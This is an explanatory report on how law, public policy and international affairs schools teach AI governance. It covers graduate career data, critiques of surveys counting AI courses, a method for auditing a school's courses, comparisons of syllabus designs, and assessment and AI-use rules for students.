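# Teaching AI governance and policy in law, public policy and international affairs schools

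## What these schools teach and whom they train

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, standards, company rules and international arrangements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Law schools, schools of public policy and administration, and schools of international affairs now teach it. Their students differ in what they already know and the jobs they go on to do, so a course that works well in one school can be a poor fit for students in another. The degrees described below are American.

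### Law schools

The JD (Juris Doctor) is the standard American law degree. Students take it after a bachelor's degree, usually over three years of full-time study, and most then sit the bar examination, the licensing test for lawyers. The LLM (Master of Laws) normally takes one year and is for people who already hold a law degree. Many LLM students trained abroad, where law is often an undergraduate subject. Some foreign law graduates take the JD instead. George Washington University Law School's *Juris Doctor (JD) Degree* describes a route that lets a limited number of them finish in two years by transferring up to 28 credit hours.

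Most JD graduates go into private practice. NALP, an association of legal career professionals, collects job data from nearly every accredited law school about ten months after graduation. Of the 32,619 employed graduates in NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report*, 60.9% were in private practice, 12.0% in government, 10.0% in judicial clerkships (jobs assisting a judge), 9.0% in public interest work and 6.7% in business. Of the 2,180 business jobs, 906 were "JD Advantage" jobs, for which a law degree helps but a bar licence is unnecessary. Company compliance jobs tend to be in this category.

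About five graduates went into private practice for each one who went into government, so these students are likelier to encounter AI rules as advisers to the companies that must follow them than as regulators. Federal hiring has also fallen. NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists* (2026) reports that the federal government, excluding clerkships, hired nearly 1,100 graduates from the class of 2024 and about 690 from the class of 2025. The 2025 class was smaller, but not by nearly enough to explain the 37% drop.

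### Schools of public policy and administration

The MPA (Master of Public Administration) focuses more on running agencies and nonprofits, including their budgets and staff, while the MPP (Master of Public Policy) focuses more on analysing and designing policy. There is some dispute over how much they differ. Kammerer and Estrella-Luna (2020), in *Law and Public Policy*, treat them as distinct degrees that lead to different jobs, but acknowledge a suggestion in the literature that the two have converged.

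The MPA is much more common than the MPP. NASPAA's *2023-2024 Annual Data Report* (2026), from the body that accredits these degrees, covers 208 programmes in 11 countries. Of the 201 that gave a degree type, 161 award an MPA and 22 an MPP. The usual time to finish is four semesters, but only 47% of one entering cohort had graduated within two years, and 71% within three. Jobs explain part of the delay, at least at Florida State University. Its *MPA Graduation Rates and Job Placement* (2025) reports that about 59% of students work during the degree, and those students take fewer classes each term. Some of them will not take an AI elective that meets on weekday afternoons or builds on a course from the term before.

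Government is the largest employer of graduates. NASPAA reports that 54.8% go into government, but that average includes programmes outside the United States, which send a much larger share into the public sector. American schools vary widely. At George Washington University (2026), in the capital, 38% of recent public affairs graduates went to public employers, 38% to nonprofits and 25% to private employers. Florida State University's *MPA Program Graduation and Employment Rates* (2026) lists state and local agencies first among its graduates' employers. Students headed for those agencies have more use for a unit on how a state agency buys and checks an automated system than for one on treaties.

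What policy students already know matters as much as where they go after graduating. Kammerer and Estrella-Luna coded the descriptions of 747 courses from a sample of 16 American MPP programmes, using data from 2017 and 2018. Of these, 243 were core courses, which every student in a programme must take, and the rest were electives. Among the core courses, 60 covered research methods, 57 covered economics and six included material on courts. Only one of the 747 courses made legal reasoning an explicit learning objective.

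Those data are old, and Kammerer and Estrella-Luna concede that a catalogue description is a rough guide to what an instructor does in class. Still, anyone teaching AI law to MPP students can expect students who can read a regression table but may never have worked through a court judgment. Law students tend to have experience with judgments but not with regression tables.

### Schools of international affairs

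Master's degrees in international affairs go by several names and usually take two years full-time. UC San Diego offers a two-year Master of International Affairs and a version lasting one to two years for people with at least five years of work experience. Georgetown University's *Master of Science in Foreign Service* consists of 48 credits, of which 18 are core, 18 belong to a concentration (a group of courses in one field, such as science, technology and international affairs) and 12 are elective. At three credits a course, students can take four electives in two years, and an AI elective would be one of those four.

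Foreign ministries hire these graduates. The employer lists for the class of 2025 in Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Graduates* include the US State Department, Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Meta and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. These lists are samples and don't give head counts. Where schools publish shares, diplomacy and government appear to employ a smaller share of graduates than the degree's name suggests. In George Washington University's *International Affairs by the Numbers* (2026), 47.5% of 80 employed graduates worked for nonprofits, 27.5% for public employers and 25% for private ones.

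Federal hiring fell here too. The Bush School's *Class of 2025 Employers* (2026), from Texas A&M, reports a federal share of 28% for its international affairs graduates, down from 44% the year before. Only 62 people answered the survey, so a few jobs can shift the figure. The University of Pittsburgh's *Employment Information* appears to record no federal jobs in 2025, down from 14% in 2024. NALP's much larger count of law graduates also shows a fall, so the decline is probably real, but no one knows how long it will last.

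Companies have made up some of the shortfall. The Fletcher School's *Careers and opportunities for international affairs graduate students* reports that the private sector's share of outcomes rose from 32% to 41% in one reporting cycle. Meg Litvinenko, who directs professional development at the school, sees strong growth in compliance and risk analysis, and says companies such as Waymo and Meta "are bringing more policy work in-house". The school is advertising its degree here, and it gives no count of AI jobs.

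Legislative staff appear only occasionally in these lists, though many people would think of them first as policymakers. The Bush School's list includes a congressional aide, and Columbia's includes the US House of Representatives as an employer. An elective entirely about drafting bills for Congress would train most of its students for a job they won't have.

### Governing AI and using AI tools

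Some courses with "AI" in the title teach the rules about AI, while others teach how lawyers or officials use AI in their ordinary work.

Santa Clara University School of Law's *NEW Course* (2025) announces a course of the first kind, AI Governance, which the school planned to offer from spring 2026 with Linsey Krolik and Lydia de la Torre as instructors. It covers the laws, policies, frameworks and practices through which organisations, governments and international bodies oversee AI, and its topics include risk management, bias, privacy and misuse. A graduate of such a course should be able to tell a company or agency what it has to do about an AI system.

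The University of Kansas ran a course of the second kind in the summer of 2025. *Integrating Generative AI in Legal Pedagogy* (Munir, 2025) describes AI for Lawyers, a one-credit course that Munir taught to seven students over five days. The students demonstrated AI tools to each other and studied cases such as *Mata v. Avianca*, in which fictional AI-generated citations appeared in court proceedings. The final project and exam component together made up half the grade. For the project, each student put legal questions to one of seven tools and marked its answers against human ones as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, performed best. Most of the tools gave wrong answers to a question about fault elements in Kansas law. The class exercise is only weak evidence about the tools, but it seems a sensible way to teach lawyers to check AI answers.

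The two subjects overlap somewhat. On the fourth day, the Kansas students reviewed more than thirty court orders, guidelines and ethics rules on lawyers' use of AI. These are rules about AI, but they govern its users. A student could finish the week knowing when to tell a judge about a chatbot's help but not what obligations a model's developer has to regulators. Munir makes the same distinction in describing the University of Michigan's law courses on autonomous weapons, vehicles and criminal sentencing, which focus on regulation rather than on AI as a legal tool.

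Public affairs schools can just as easily blur the line between using AI and governing it, since "AI for policymakers" might mean drafting memos with a chatbot or deciding what rules chatbots should follow. The quickest way to tell which a course teaches is to look at its assignments. Governance students might analyze a company's legal duties rather than score and compare research tools. Course titles are a poor guide, and so are course totals. Munir, for example, repeats a count of at least seventeen AI-related courses at Georgetown's law school without saying how many are of each kind.

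### The terms instructors use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being one simply because more capable models are released, so a reading list organised around named models soon goes out of date.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as mass casualties from misuse or humans losing control of a system. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity's survival or whole future is at stake. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, wrongful automated decisions and deepfakes. A single system can involve both catastrophic risk and present harms, but instructors often choose different readings and guest speakers for each.

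Other terms describe the format of a course. In a clinic, supervised students earn credit by doing legal or policy work for real clients. In a practicum, students earn credit by doing a project for an outside partner, such as a city government, without a lawyer-client relationship. A joint course deliberately enrols computing students together with law or policy students. In a simulation, students play decision-makers in a scenario that responds to their choices. A simulation carried out mainly through discussion is called a tabletop exercise.

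Law schools must also use narrower official definitions. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2025), which accredits them, lists three kinds of "experiential" course: simulation courses, law clinics and field placements, in which students work in an outside office. In a simulation course, students practice lawyering without an actual client, on facts that a faculty member has devised or adopted. The simulation course must be a whole course, so one afternoon's crisis exercise in a lecture course would not qualify.

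The label matters because the ABA requires each student to earn at least six experiential credits, according to the Association of American Law Schools' *Glossary for Experiential Education* (2017). A clinic that counts towards the six can recruit students more easily than an elective that does not. The glossary also notes that some schools have created courses that fit none of the three definitions neatly, so anyone proposing an AI practicum at a law school should ask early how the school will classify it.

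Even the ABA's authority is less settled than it was. The Bar Examiner, a magazine on lawyer licensing, notes that many jurisdictions admit only graduates of ABA-approved schools to the bar. But the New York State Bar Association's *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education* reports that the supreme courts of Texas and Florida dropped that requirement in January 2026. In August, according to MLex's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard*, staff at the US Department of Education recommended ending the ABA's recognition as an accreditor. The education secretary will make the final decision. A school planning a clinic for the next five years therefore cannot be sure who will set the rules on credits by the end of that period.

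### Why now, and what a designer has to decide

Events in 2026 have given these courses more material and created more work for their graduates. Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on providers of general-purpose AI models. US states including California and New York have new laws on frontier models, and in September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Developers need people to write their submissions to the Commission, which needs people to read them, and diplomats have to prepare for the next meeting with Beijing. This doesn't prove that a university course is the best preparation for such work.

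A course designer would do well to start by finding out how much AI governance schools already teach, since a new course may duplicate an existing one or fill a gap. The designer then has to decide what to cover and how much students without a technical background need to understand about AI systems. Rules for frontier models need a separate decision because they are new and rely on technical measures that most law and policy students have never encountered. The designer also has to divide the weeks between catastrophic risk and present harms and, for students of security and international relations, decide how much time to spend on military uses and relations between states.

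The school then decides whether to admit computing students, whether to work with real clients or partners, and whether to run a crisis exercise. A school with several such courses can consider whether they add up to a concentration, a certificate or a degree, and applicants can ask the same before paying for one. Finally, the school decides how to find out whether any of this makes graduates better at their jobs. It is best to decide this before the first class meets, so that the school can measure what students already know.

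## Measuring how much AI governance is taught now

No one has a reliable figure for how many schools teach AI governance. The best counts suggest that about a third of American law schools offer some optional teaching on AI, much of it on using AI tools, and that about one in seven leading public affairs programmes has a course on AI or digital governance. No one appears to have counted courses at international affairs schools. Some surveys give much higher numbers, but they rely mostly on schools that chose to answer.

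### The 55% figure

The most quoted figure comes from the ABA's *AI and Legal Education Survey Results 2024* (2024). An ABA task force wrote to 200 law school deans and received 29 replies between late December 2023 and mid-February 2024. Sixteen of the 29 schools (55%) said they offered classes focused primarily on teaching students about AI, and 83% said students could learn to use AI in a class, clinic or similar setting.

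Reuters reported that more than half of law schools now offered AI classes. Robert Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, objected on his blog LawSites that 16 schools are only 8% of the 197 accredited law schools in the United States. He was right that Reuters had misread the survey. But 8% is a poor estimate too, since it assumes that no school outside the 29 taught an AI class. The opposite assumption, that all 168 of the others did, gives the top of the range:

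- Lowest share: 16 / 197 = 8%
- Highest share: (16 + 168) / 197 = 93%

The sum assumes the replies came from 29 different accredited schools, which may be slightly off because 200 deans is more than the number of accredited schools. Either way, the survey rules out very little. The national share would be 55% only if the schools that didn't reply were like those that did, and they probably weren't. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School and one of the survey's authors, told Ambrogi that schools already doing more with AI might have been more inclined to respond.

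Even the count of 16 schools may be too high. The classes they listed include E-Discovery; Fintech Law & Policy; and Blockchain, Cryptocurrency, and Law. The ABA acknowledges that some of the classes covered AI among other topics. The survey didn't ask about governance separately, so it can't be used to estimate a minimum number of schools that teach it.

The survey report called its method informal and warned that the results were not scientifically reliable, but people who repeat the number often leave out the warning. The ABA Journal's *ABA's artificial intelligence task force releases law school survey* said that law schools were "overwhelmingly" bringing AI into their curriculums. The task force's second-year report, published in December 2025, reused the 2024 survey. eDiscovery Today's *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI* (2025) made this clear by giving the survey's date and number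 of respondents (29). Ambrogi's *ABA Task Force* (LawSites, 2025) gave neither and said that more than half of responding schools "now" offer AI courses.

By April 2026, eDiscovery Today's *Law Schools Are Getting Serious About Offering AI Education* (2026) had repeated a claim that over 55% of all ABA-accredited law schools offered dedicated AI courses as of 2025, and that over 90% were considering or planning curriculum changes. These look like the old percentages (the ABA's results section gives the second as 93%) applied to every law school in the country. It is worth checking whether any reference to "55% of law schools" is based on the same 16 schools.

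### Other counts of law schools

Bloomberg Law's survey has the same problem, but worse. According to the ABA Journal's *Law schools beef up artificial intelligence skills training*, 25 of 28 schools said in questionnaires collected between October and December 2025 that they offered AI-focused courses. The schools were supplying data for Bloomberg Law's *Law School Innovation Program*, which recognises innovative schools, so a school with no innovations to report had little reason to take part. The same calculation as before gives a national range of 13% to 98%. The most common subjects were legal ethics, AI literacy, and research and writing with AI, which are mainly skills for practising lawyers.

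Searching course catalogues avoids the bias that can arise when only some schools reply to a survey. Johnson and Shen (2021), in *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the public course listings of 197 law schools and counted any course that devoted at least a third of its content to law and AI. They found such courses at 51 schools (26%) from spring 2016 through the 2019–20 academic year. The thirty highest-ranked schools had 68 of the 115 courses, while the bottom hundred had 12.

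Johnson and Shen also sorted the courses by subject, which makes their study more useful here than some newer ones. Sixty were overviews of legal issues raised by AI, 31 were about AI in legal practice, and only five were about war or national security. Excluding the legal practice courses leaves about 85. This figure predates ChatGPT, but it is the closest there is to a national count of AI governance courses in law schools.

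A 2024 count relied on professors to report their own courses. After criticizing the ABA coverage, Ambrogi counted the courses on a list kept by two law professors, April Dawson and Daniel Linna. LawSites' *Remember That ABA Survey of Law Schools with AI Classes* (2024) reports his total of 99 courses at 62 law schools, or 31% of American law schools. He knew the list was incomplete because it omitted courses he had heard of at Georgetown and Cornell.

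The gaps are larger than that. Harvard, Stanford and Georgetown had the most courses in Johnson and Shen's study (nine, eight and eight), but none of them is among Ambrogi's 62 schools. So the apparent rise from 26% to 31% doesn't reliably measure growth, although growth seems likely. The 62 schools do give a better minimum for the ABA's early 2024 range, if the professors described their courses accurately.

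The newest count comes from an online archive that Perlman launched in 2026. LawSites' *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026) reports that the archive covers 128 of 196 law schools. The archive lists 66 with optional AI teaching, such as electives, certificates and clinics, and 26 with mandatory teaching. A school can be on both lists, so adding the two numbers could count some schools twice.

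Perlman used ChatGPT to find many of the sources and help write the summaries, and he has not checked every entry himself. Ambrogi analysed the spreadsheet with help from Claude, another AI model. According to the archive, a school missing from a category may still have something that belongs there. The 66 schools, about 34% of the total, are therefore a provisional minimum for AI teaching of any kind. The mandatory teaching is mostly about using AI tools. For example, UC Law San Francisco will require a lab in AI-enabled lawyering, and the law school at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas is adding a required course in responsible AI use.

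### Public affairs and international affairs

The largest count for public affairs comes from Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age's *We reviewed 200 public policy masters degrees. Only one teaches AI governance*. The organisation looked at the courses in the master's programmes it considered the top 100 in the United States and the top 100 in Europe.

| Programmes offering | US (of 100) | Europe (of 100) |
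|---|---|---|
| A core course covering AI or digital governance or ethics | 0 | 1 |
| An elective covering AI or digital governance or ethics | 13 | 14 |
| A core course on IT or digital technologies | 12 | 17 |
| An elective on IT or digital technologies | 40 | 30 or 31 |

The one core course is at Linköping University in Sweden. The title's claim that only one programme teaches AI governance is true only of core courses, since 27 electives cover AI or digital governance or ethics. The text also says that "less than 30%" of programmes have a core course on technology, but the figures for the two regions add up to 29 programmes out of 200, or 14.5%. Perhaps someone read 29 programmes as 29%. The number of European technology electives is also inconsistent, given as 30 in one place and 31 in another.

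Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age campaigns to move this kind of teaching from electives into core courses, and it promotes its own syllabus. It therefore has a reason to stress the gap, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. A bigger problem is that the article doesn't specify which ranking the reviewers used, how they searched, or how much AI content a course needed to qualify. The category "AI/digital governance or ethics" could include a data privacy course that barely mentions AI.

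A list of the top 100 programmes also leaves out a large part of the field, since NASPAA's *2024-2025 Annual Roster of Accredited Programs* (2025) has 207 accredited programmes at 193 schools. If public affairs schools follow the pattern that Johnson and Shen found in law, the missing programmes offer less. But the reviewers may have overlooked courses with uninformative titles. The finding that core courses are very rare probably holds, because even a tenfold undercount would mean only ten programmes out of 200.

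*From colleagues to conferences* (2026) surveyed instructors in NASPAA-accredited programmes about where they learn about AI for their teaching, so its results don't show whether those programmes teach AI governance. The survey received 92 responses to 4,208 emails, a rate of about 2%. Nearly 88% of respondents had taken at least one opportunity to learn about AI, but instructors who care about AI were presumably the most likely to respond.

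A first count of AI governance courses at international affairs schools would take fairly little work. The Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs has 41 full members and 30 affiliates, according to a copy of an encyclopaedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, and one researcher could read all 71 sets of course listings. Until someone does, any claim that these schools lead or lag behind law schools in teaching the subject is a guess.

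### What the counts miss

Most of these counts combine courses on using AI with courses on governing it, which can badly mislead readers. In a neighbouring field, *Fueling Conversations* (2025) examined 51 information schools in the United States and Canada and found AI-related courses at 29 of them. Most of the courses were technical, and only a few covered ethical, social, cultural or legal questions. Someone told only that most of these schools teach AI could easily assume that this includes the law.

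Searches of course titles can miss teaching on AI. BU Law, at Boston University, counts Advanced Legal Research towards a certificate in AI, but a search for "AI" in course titles would not find it. CU Denver School of Public Affairs' *New Special Course Explores What It Means to Be an AI‑Ready Public* announces a summer course on AI in government under the label "Special Topics", and some catalogues print only that label. Johnson and Shen point out that their search would have missed an evidence course that spent weeks on deepfakes.

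A listed course may not run. The University of Oklahoma's *Course Offerings* states that not every international relations course is available at every site, and Duke Sanford's *MPA Curriculum* describes its list as a sample. None of the counts above includes enrolment, so an elective with eight students counts the same as a required course with two hundred.

One way around this problem is to ask students. The ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* reports that 15% of the 1,874 law students surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute in April 2026 said AI was not part of the curriculum at all. But those students may not know about electives they never took, and the survey was mainly about using AI in practice.

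### Auditing one school

A school can measure its own teaching much better than any of these surveys do, because it has its own syllabi and enrolment records. The audit should start with a list from the registrar of every course that ran in a chosen period, such as the last two academic years. Unlike the catalogue, this list leaves out courses that weren't taught and includes one-off special topics. It should also cover courses elsewhere in the university that the school's students can take for credit.

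The next step is to find the courses to examine closely. Johnson and Shen searched for "artificial", "AI", "A.I.", "robot" and "technology". An auditor could add "algorithm", "automated", "machine learning", "data" and "digital". It would also help to read the syllabus of every core course and every special topics course, whether or not the search finds them, because there are few enough to read and these are the courses where a search is most likely to miss something important.

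The auditor should write the coding rules before reading the syllabi. Johnson and Shen's one-third rule is a sensible start. Under it, a 14-session course would qualify with five sessions on AI but not with four. The auditor should then code each session as governance, tool use, both or neither. The rules should cover ambiguous cases, such as a class on court rules about lawyers' use of chatbots. The auditor should also record courses that fall below the threshold, because even one session in a core course reaches every student.

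A second person should then code the same syllabi without seeing the first person's answers. Simple agreement between the two can look better than it is, since most courses obviously have nothing to do with AI. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 40 syllabi. Both say yes to six and no to 30, and each says yes to two that the other rejects. They agree on 36 of 40, or 90%. But each says yes 20% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is decent but could be better. The coders should discuss the four disputed courses, rewrite whichever rule caused the disagreement and code again.

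Instructors can correct errors in the documents. Johnson and Shen emailed 75 professors, and 47% replied. They used the replies to remove some courses from the database and add others. Instructors should be easier to reach when the person asking works at the same school.

The auditor can then add enrolment. A 14-session elective on AI governance with 15 students provides 210 student-sessions, each being one student attending one session. A single session in a core course with 200 students provides 200. A catalogue search would find the elective but miss the core session. Student-sessions don't measure depth, however, and the elective's students would learn much more about the subject than those who attend one core session. It would also help to calculate the share of each graduating class that took at least one governance course, since the same students may be filling several electives.

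Comparing the school with its competitors is harder, because the auditor will have only public information about them. In an earlier inventory of public affairs schools, NYU Wagner hand-coded websites and programme descriptions and took other details from NASPAA's database. An auditor who does something similar should code the school from its public website too. Otherwise the school will look better than its competitors because the auditor could read its syllabi.

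Some syllabi will be missing, and the auditor should count those courses as unknown rather than as not qualifying. If eight courses qualify and five syllabi are missing, the school teaches between 8 and 13 AI governance courses, and the audit should give both numbers.

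## Choosing the contents of a law or public policy course

The best way to choose the contents of a new course is to pick a task that graduates should be able to do, then work backwards to the readings and assignments. An audit only shows a school what it already teaches. Most published syllabi follow one of three designs: a survey of legal fields, a course on company compliance, or a policy course that starts from a problem. No one appears to have compared how students do after each, so any judgment about whom each design suits has to be based on the syllabi.

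### Surveys by legal field

A survey course covers how existing fields of law apply to AI, one field at a time. An early example, at the University of Miami in spring 2024, had 26 classes. Most of the first nine were about AI systems themselves. The course then covered subjects such as discrimination, copyright, privacy and medicine, with four classes on governance near the end.

In *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Ferraro and Jaffer (2026) describe a smaller course at George Mason's law school. It has 10 to 20 students and meets for two hours a week.

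| Classes | Subject | One of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How AI works; policy issues | A Copyright Office explanation of AI training |
| 2–4 | Patents and copyright | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on fair use |
| 5–7 | Product liability, deepfakes, discrimination, defamation, privacy | *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on harm from a chatbot |
| 8–9 | National security and war | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
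| 10–12 | State and federal AI rules | Colorado's AI Act |
| 13 | The EU AI Act | A European Parliament summary |

Most of the reading is cases, statutes and regulations rather than commentary on them. The syllabus gives page counts for the first 12 classes, which range from 23 to 52 and average about 42. Apart from participation, the grade depends entirely on one final exam, taken without internet access.

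The course trains students to recognise the legal problems in a set of facts, whatever the field of law. A law firm associate needs that skill when a client's chatbot defames someone or its hiring tool screens out older applicants. Students get much less practice at designing rules. They read seven state laws in two weeks, and the exam asks for legal and policy proposals, but the syllabus lists no written work in which they could practise making one beforehand. The course suits JD students going into general practice. An MPP student who has never worked through a judgment would struggle with the third class, which assigns 52 pages of copyright rulings.

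A survey can also cover fewer fields. The University of Texas' *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has one module on the technology and its supply chain, then one each on consumer protection, antitrust and content moderation. Students write an investigations memo at midterm and take an issue-spotting final exam. The course description doesn't mention copyright or product liability. But a student who wants to work for a state attorney general would probably gain more from three fields and practice writing up an investigation than from ten fields at two hours each.

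### Compliance courses

A compliance course teaches students to turn legal duties into procedures that a company can follow. Florida State University's *AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance* describes a law course in three parts. The first covers responsibility within the company, including the board's duties and the disclosures that securities law requires. The second covers intellectual property, vendor, data privacy, cybersecurity and reputational risks. In the third, students learn to design and audit compliance policies, with attention to industries such as health care and finance. Santa Clara's AI Governance course covers some of the same topics.

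Instructors who want ready-made materials can adapt the free casebooks on the platform H2O. H2O's *AI and the Law* (2024), updated in January 2026, covers one topic a week, with exercises after each. Over the semester, students complete assignments that build towards an AI compliance plan for a corporation. H2O's *How to Use This Textbook (for Students)*, a chapter of study tips, tells students to read a framing email and try an exercise before opening the readings. This order suits this kind of course because compliance staff usually meet the problem before they know which law applies.

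If a hospital wants to buy software that ranks patients by urgency, a compliance student should be able to say who has to approve the purchase, what the vendor must disclose, which records the hospital should keep and who can switch the system off. Few survey courses ask for anything as specific. But a compliance course takes the rules as given, so its students could finish without asking whether a required audit catches anything or whether the law should exist. The design suits future in-house lawyers and the "JD Advantage" graduates who go into compliance, but it is a poor choice for someone who will be writing the rules.

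### Policy-school courses

Courses at policy schools vary more in design, partly because "AI policy" can mean a government's use of AI, its regulation of companies, or what companies decide for themselves.

George Washington University's *AI & Public Policy* announces a course of the first type. The course covers AI in the design and delivery of public services, in areas such as health care and transportation, through workshops, guest lectures and projects. This suits students who plan to work in government agencies. In the projects, students apply AI tools to policy problems, so the instructor has to make sure that they also learn to govern AI. One way would be to have students write the conditions under which an agency could buy the tool they used.

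Purdue's course is about corporate power. *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026) divides it into eight topics: the corporate landscape, data and software, soft law (voluntary standards and principles), hard law, internal controls, procurement and culture, audits, and future trends. Students play the AI governance lead at a real publicly traded company. They submit a two- to three-page outline at midterm, then write a 10–12 page strategy for the board and record a short presentation. These three assignments make up half the grade, and quizzes and online discussion make up the rest.

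The course is online and has no fixed meeting times, which helps students with jobs. It also covers whether companies' efforts serve society and which policies might change their incentives, questions that a compliance course can easily skip. Its coverage of law is weak. The only required reading on hard law is a Congressional Research Service report on American and international approaches, so a student could write a strategy for a company without having read any statute that binds it.

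Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, taught at Syracuse, is a more general course for undergraduates and graduate students together. Its six units cover philosophy, technology, business, geopolitics, domestic policy and long-term questions. An in-class exam in the eighth week tests the basics, and each unit ends in a formal debate. The debates make students defend a position against someone who has prepared the other side, which is better practice for policy work than a general discussion. The "Policy" unit has only four sessions, and one of them is a debate. The course would be a good introduction for students who know nothing about AI, but it wouldn't teach them to write a regulation.

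### Starting from doctrine or from a problem

Law courses follow doctrine, the rules that courts and legislatures have built up in each field, for good reasons. Most AI disputes come to court under laws that predate modern AI, so the cases are about tort, copyright, privacy and discrimination. Students have already taken torts and can build on it. Law professors also tend to specialise by field, and exams test whether students can apply rules to facts.

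Instructors disagree about whether AI law has become a field of its own. Bambauer and Villasenor (2024), in *AI, Technology, and the Law*, told their Florida students that it was "still constructing its foundation" and that covering it properly required a survey. Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, think the field is developed enough for a casebook of cases, statutes and rules, taught in lectures with a final exam. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because students of a new field would still have to learn the discrimination law that applies to a hiring tool.

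Policy students are more likely than law students to be asked what a government should do, so their courses tend to start from a problem and compare policy instruments, such as bans, licences, disclosure rules, liability, subsidies and conditions on public purchasing.

George Mason's law students read *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a rejected job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 the court let part of the case go ahead, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. A law class would ask whether that theory fits the statute and whether it would cover a vendor that only supplied a score.

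A policy class would start with the rejected applicants and ask how to reduce unfair rejections. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias. Students could compare that with vendor liability or a ban on particular tools. They would have to ask who pays, whether the city can tell if an employer is complying, and what employers would do instead. For instance, if the audit requirement applies only to tools that largely replace a manager's judgment, a company might have a manager glance at each score and claim an exemption.

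Neither kind of school has to follow its usual pattern. Princeton's public policy school offered a course organized mostly by legal field. Henderson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy*, assigns complaints, judgments and statutes on copyright, tort, free speech and discrimination, and spends four sessions on the administrative state, meaning the agencies that make and enforce rules. But he gives no exam, and his questions are about policy. In the week on *Mobley*, students consider whether liability should extend past Workday to the company that supplies the model its product runs on. Farahany (2025), by contrast, in *Thinking Freely with Nita Farahany*, describes a class in her Duke law course under the title "When AI Fails, Who Pays?", which puts the policy problem ahead of the legal doctrine.

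Policy students should learn what existing law does before they propose new laws, or they will keep proposing duties that tort law has imposed for a century. Law students need at least one assignment in which litigation is only one of the options.

### A separate course or units in core courses

A school could skip the elective and put AI into courses that students already take. The best argument for this is that it reaches everyone, including students who would never choose a technology course. Students also learn about an AI problem alongside the tools for solving it. A torts class could use *Garcia* to discuss whether a chatbot is a product. A statistics class could use a study from Purdue's reading list about a health care algorithm that predicted patients' health needs from their costs. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money had been spent on their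 care. The example teaches students to question what a variable measures, which a statistics class should teach anyway.

Some course materials already exist. *Copyright Law in the Age of AI* (2026) is a free general casebook with 28 chapters and 177 decisions, and AI comes up throughout. H2O's *Hot Topics* puts an AI governance unit in a casebook on corporate compliance, in the same chapter as crisis management and business continuity.

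The best case for a separate course is that some of the most important material doesn't belong in any core course. A torts professor, for example, won't spend a week on California's frontier model law. A separate course also gives students time to draft something, get comments and revise it, which they can't do in a single afternoon of a regulation class. The school needs only one instructor who knows the subject, whereas adding AI units to six core courses would require six, and any of them who fell behind schedule would likely cut the AI unit first.

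Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, prefer embedding the subject in other courses to teaching it separately, which they think leaves it fragmented. They concede that embedding depends heavily on each instructor's expertise and can leave students without a general framework to apply across cases. Their review is mostly about adding ethics to technical courses, so it can't settle whether a torts class should cover chatbots. They also say the field lacks robust evidence on which teaching approaches work.

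Whether a school adds AI sessions to core courses or offers a separate elective should depend on its aim. If it wants every graduate to recognise an AI problem, it should add a session or two to core courses and give the instructors a short case, an exercise and teaching notes. If it wants some graduates to be able to write or analyse a rule, it needs a separate elective. A school that can do both should start with the core courses, because the elective can then skip the introductory material.

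### Assessment and rules on AI use

Students tend to work on what is graded, so assessment deserves as much thought as the reading list. The traditional law school method is the issue-spotting exam, in which students are given invented facts, find as many legal problems as they can and argue each from both sides. It is quick to run and tests coverage well, but it need not require students to consider what the law ought to be.

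A research paper lets a student go much deeper into one question, but the usual risk is that the student writes it in the last week. To prevent this, Henderson splits the paper's 55% of the course grade at Princeton into 10% for a proposal and literature review in October, 15% for a draft in November and 30% for the final version in December.

A policy memo is closer to what policy staff write. H2O's *A template syllabus*, for a course on reducing AI risks through law, has students address their memos to a specific official who could act on the proposal. The memo counts for 30% of the grade. Half of that is for how well the proposal answers the risk and how carefully the student evaluates whether it would work, and only five points are for the quality of the writing. Students then present their case in a ten-minute pitch. Addressing the memo to a specific official is the best part of this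 design, because a student writing to a state insurance commissioner has to find out what the commissioner is allowed to do.

Compliance plans and Purdue's board strategy both have the advantage of being written for a reader who has a limited budget and can approve only certain things. A mixed class may need more than one set of requirements. In a joint course at Stanford University, for example, law students have different requirements from everyone else.

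Instructors also have to decide what students may do with AI tools. A rule against "using AI" is too vague to follow, and two recent syllabi show that instructors can treat the same act differently. In their University of Houston syllabus, *Artificial Intelligence*, Levine and Todd (2026) ban AI-generated work in assessments but let students use AI to check the clarity and strength of their own prose. Schiff and Shankar forbid students to have AI improve their text automatically but let them use it to suggest edits. A student could easily break either rule without meaning to, so it helps to list permitted and forbidden acts, as both syllabi do.

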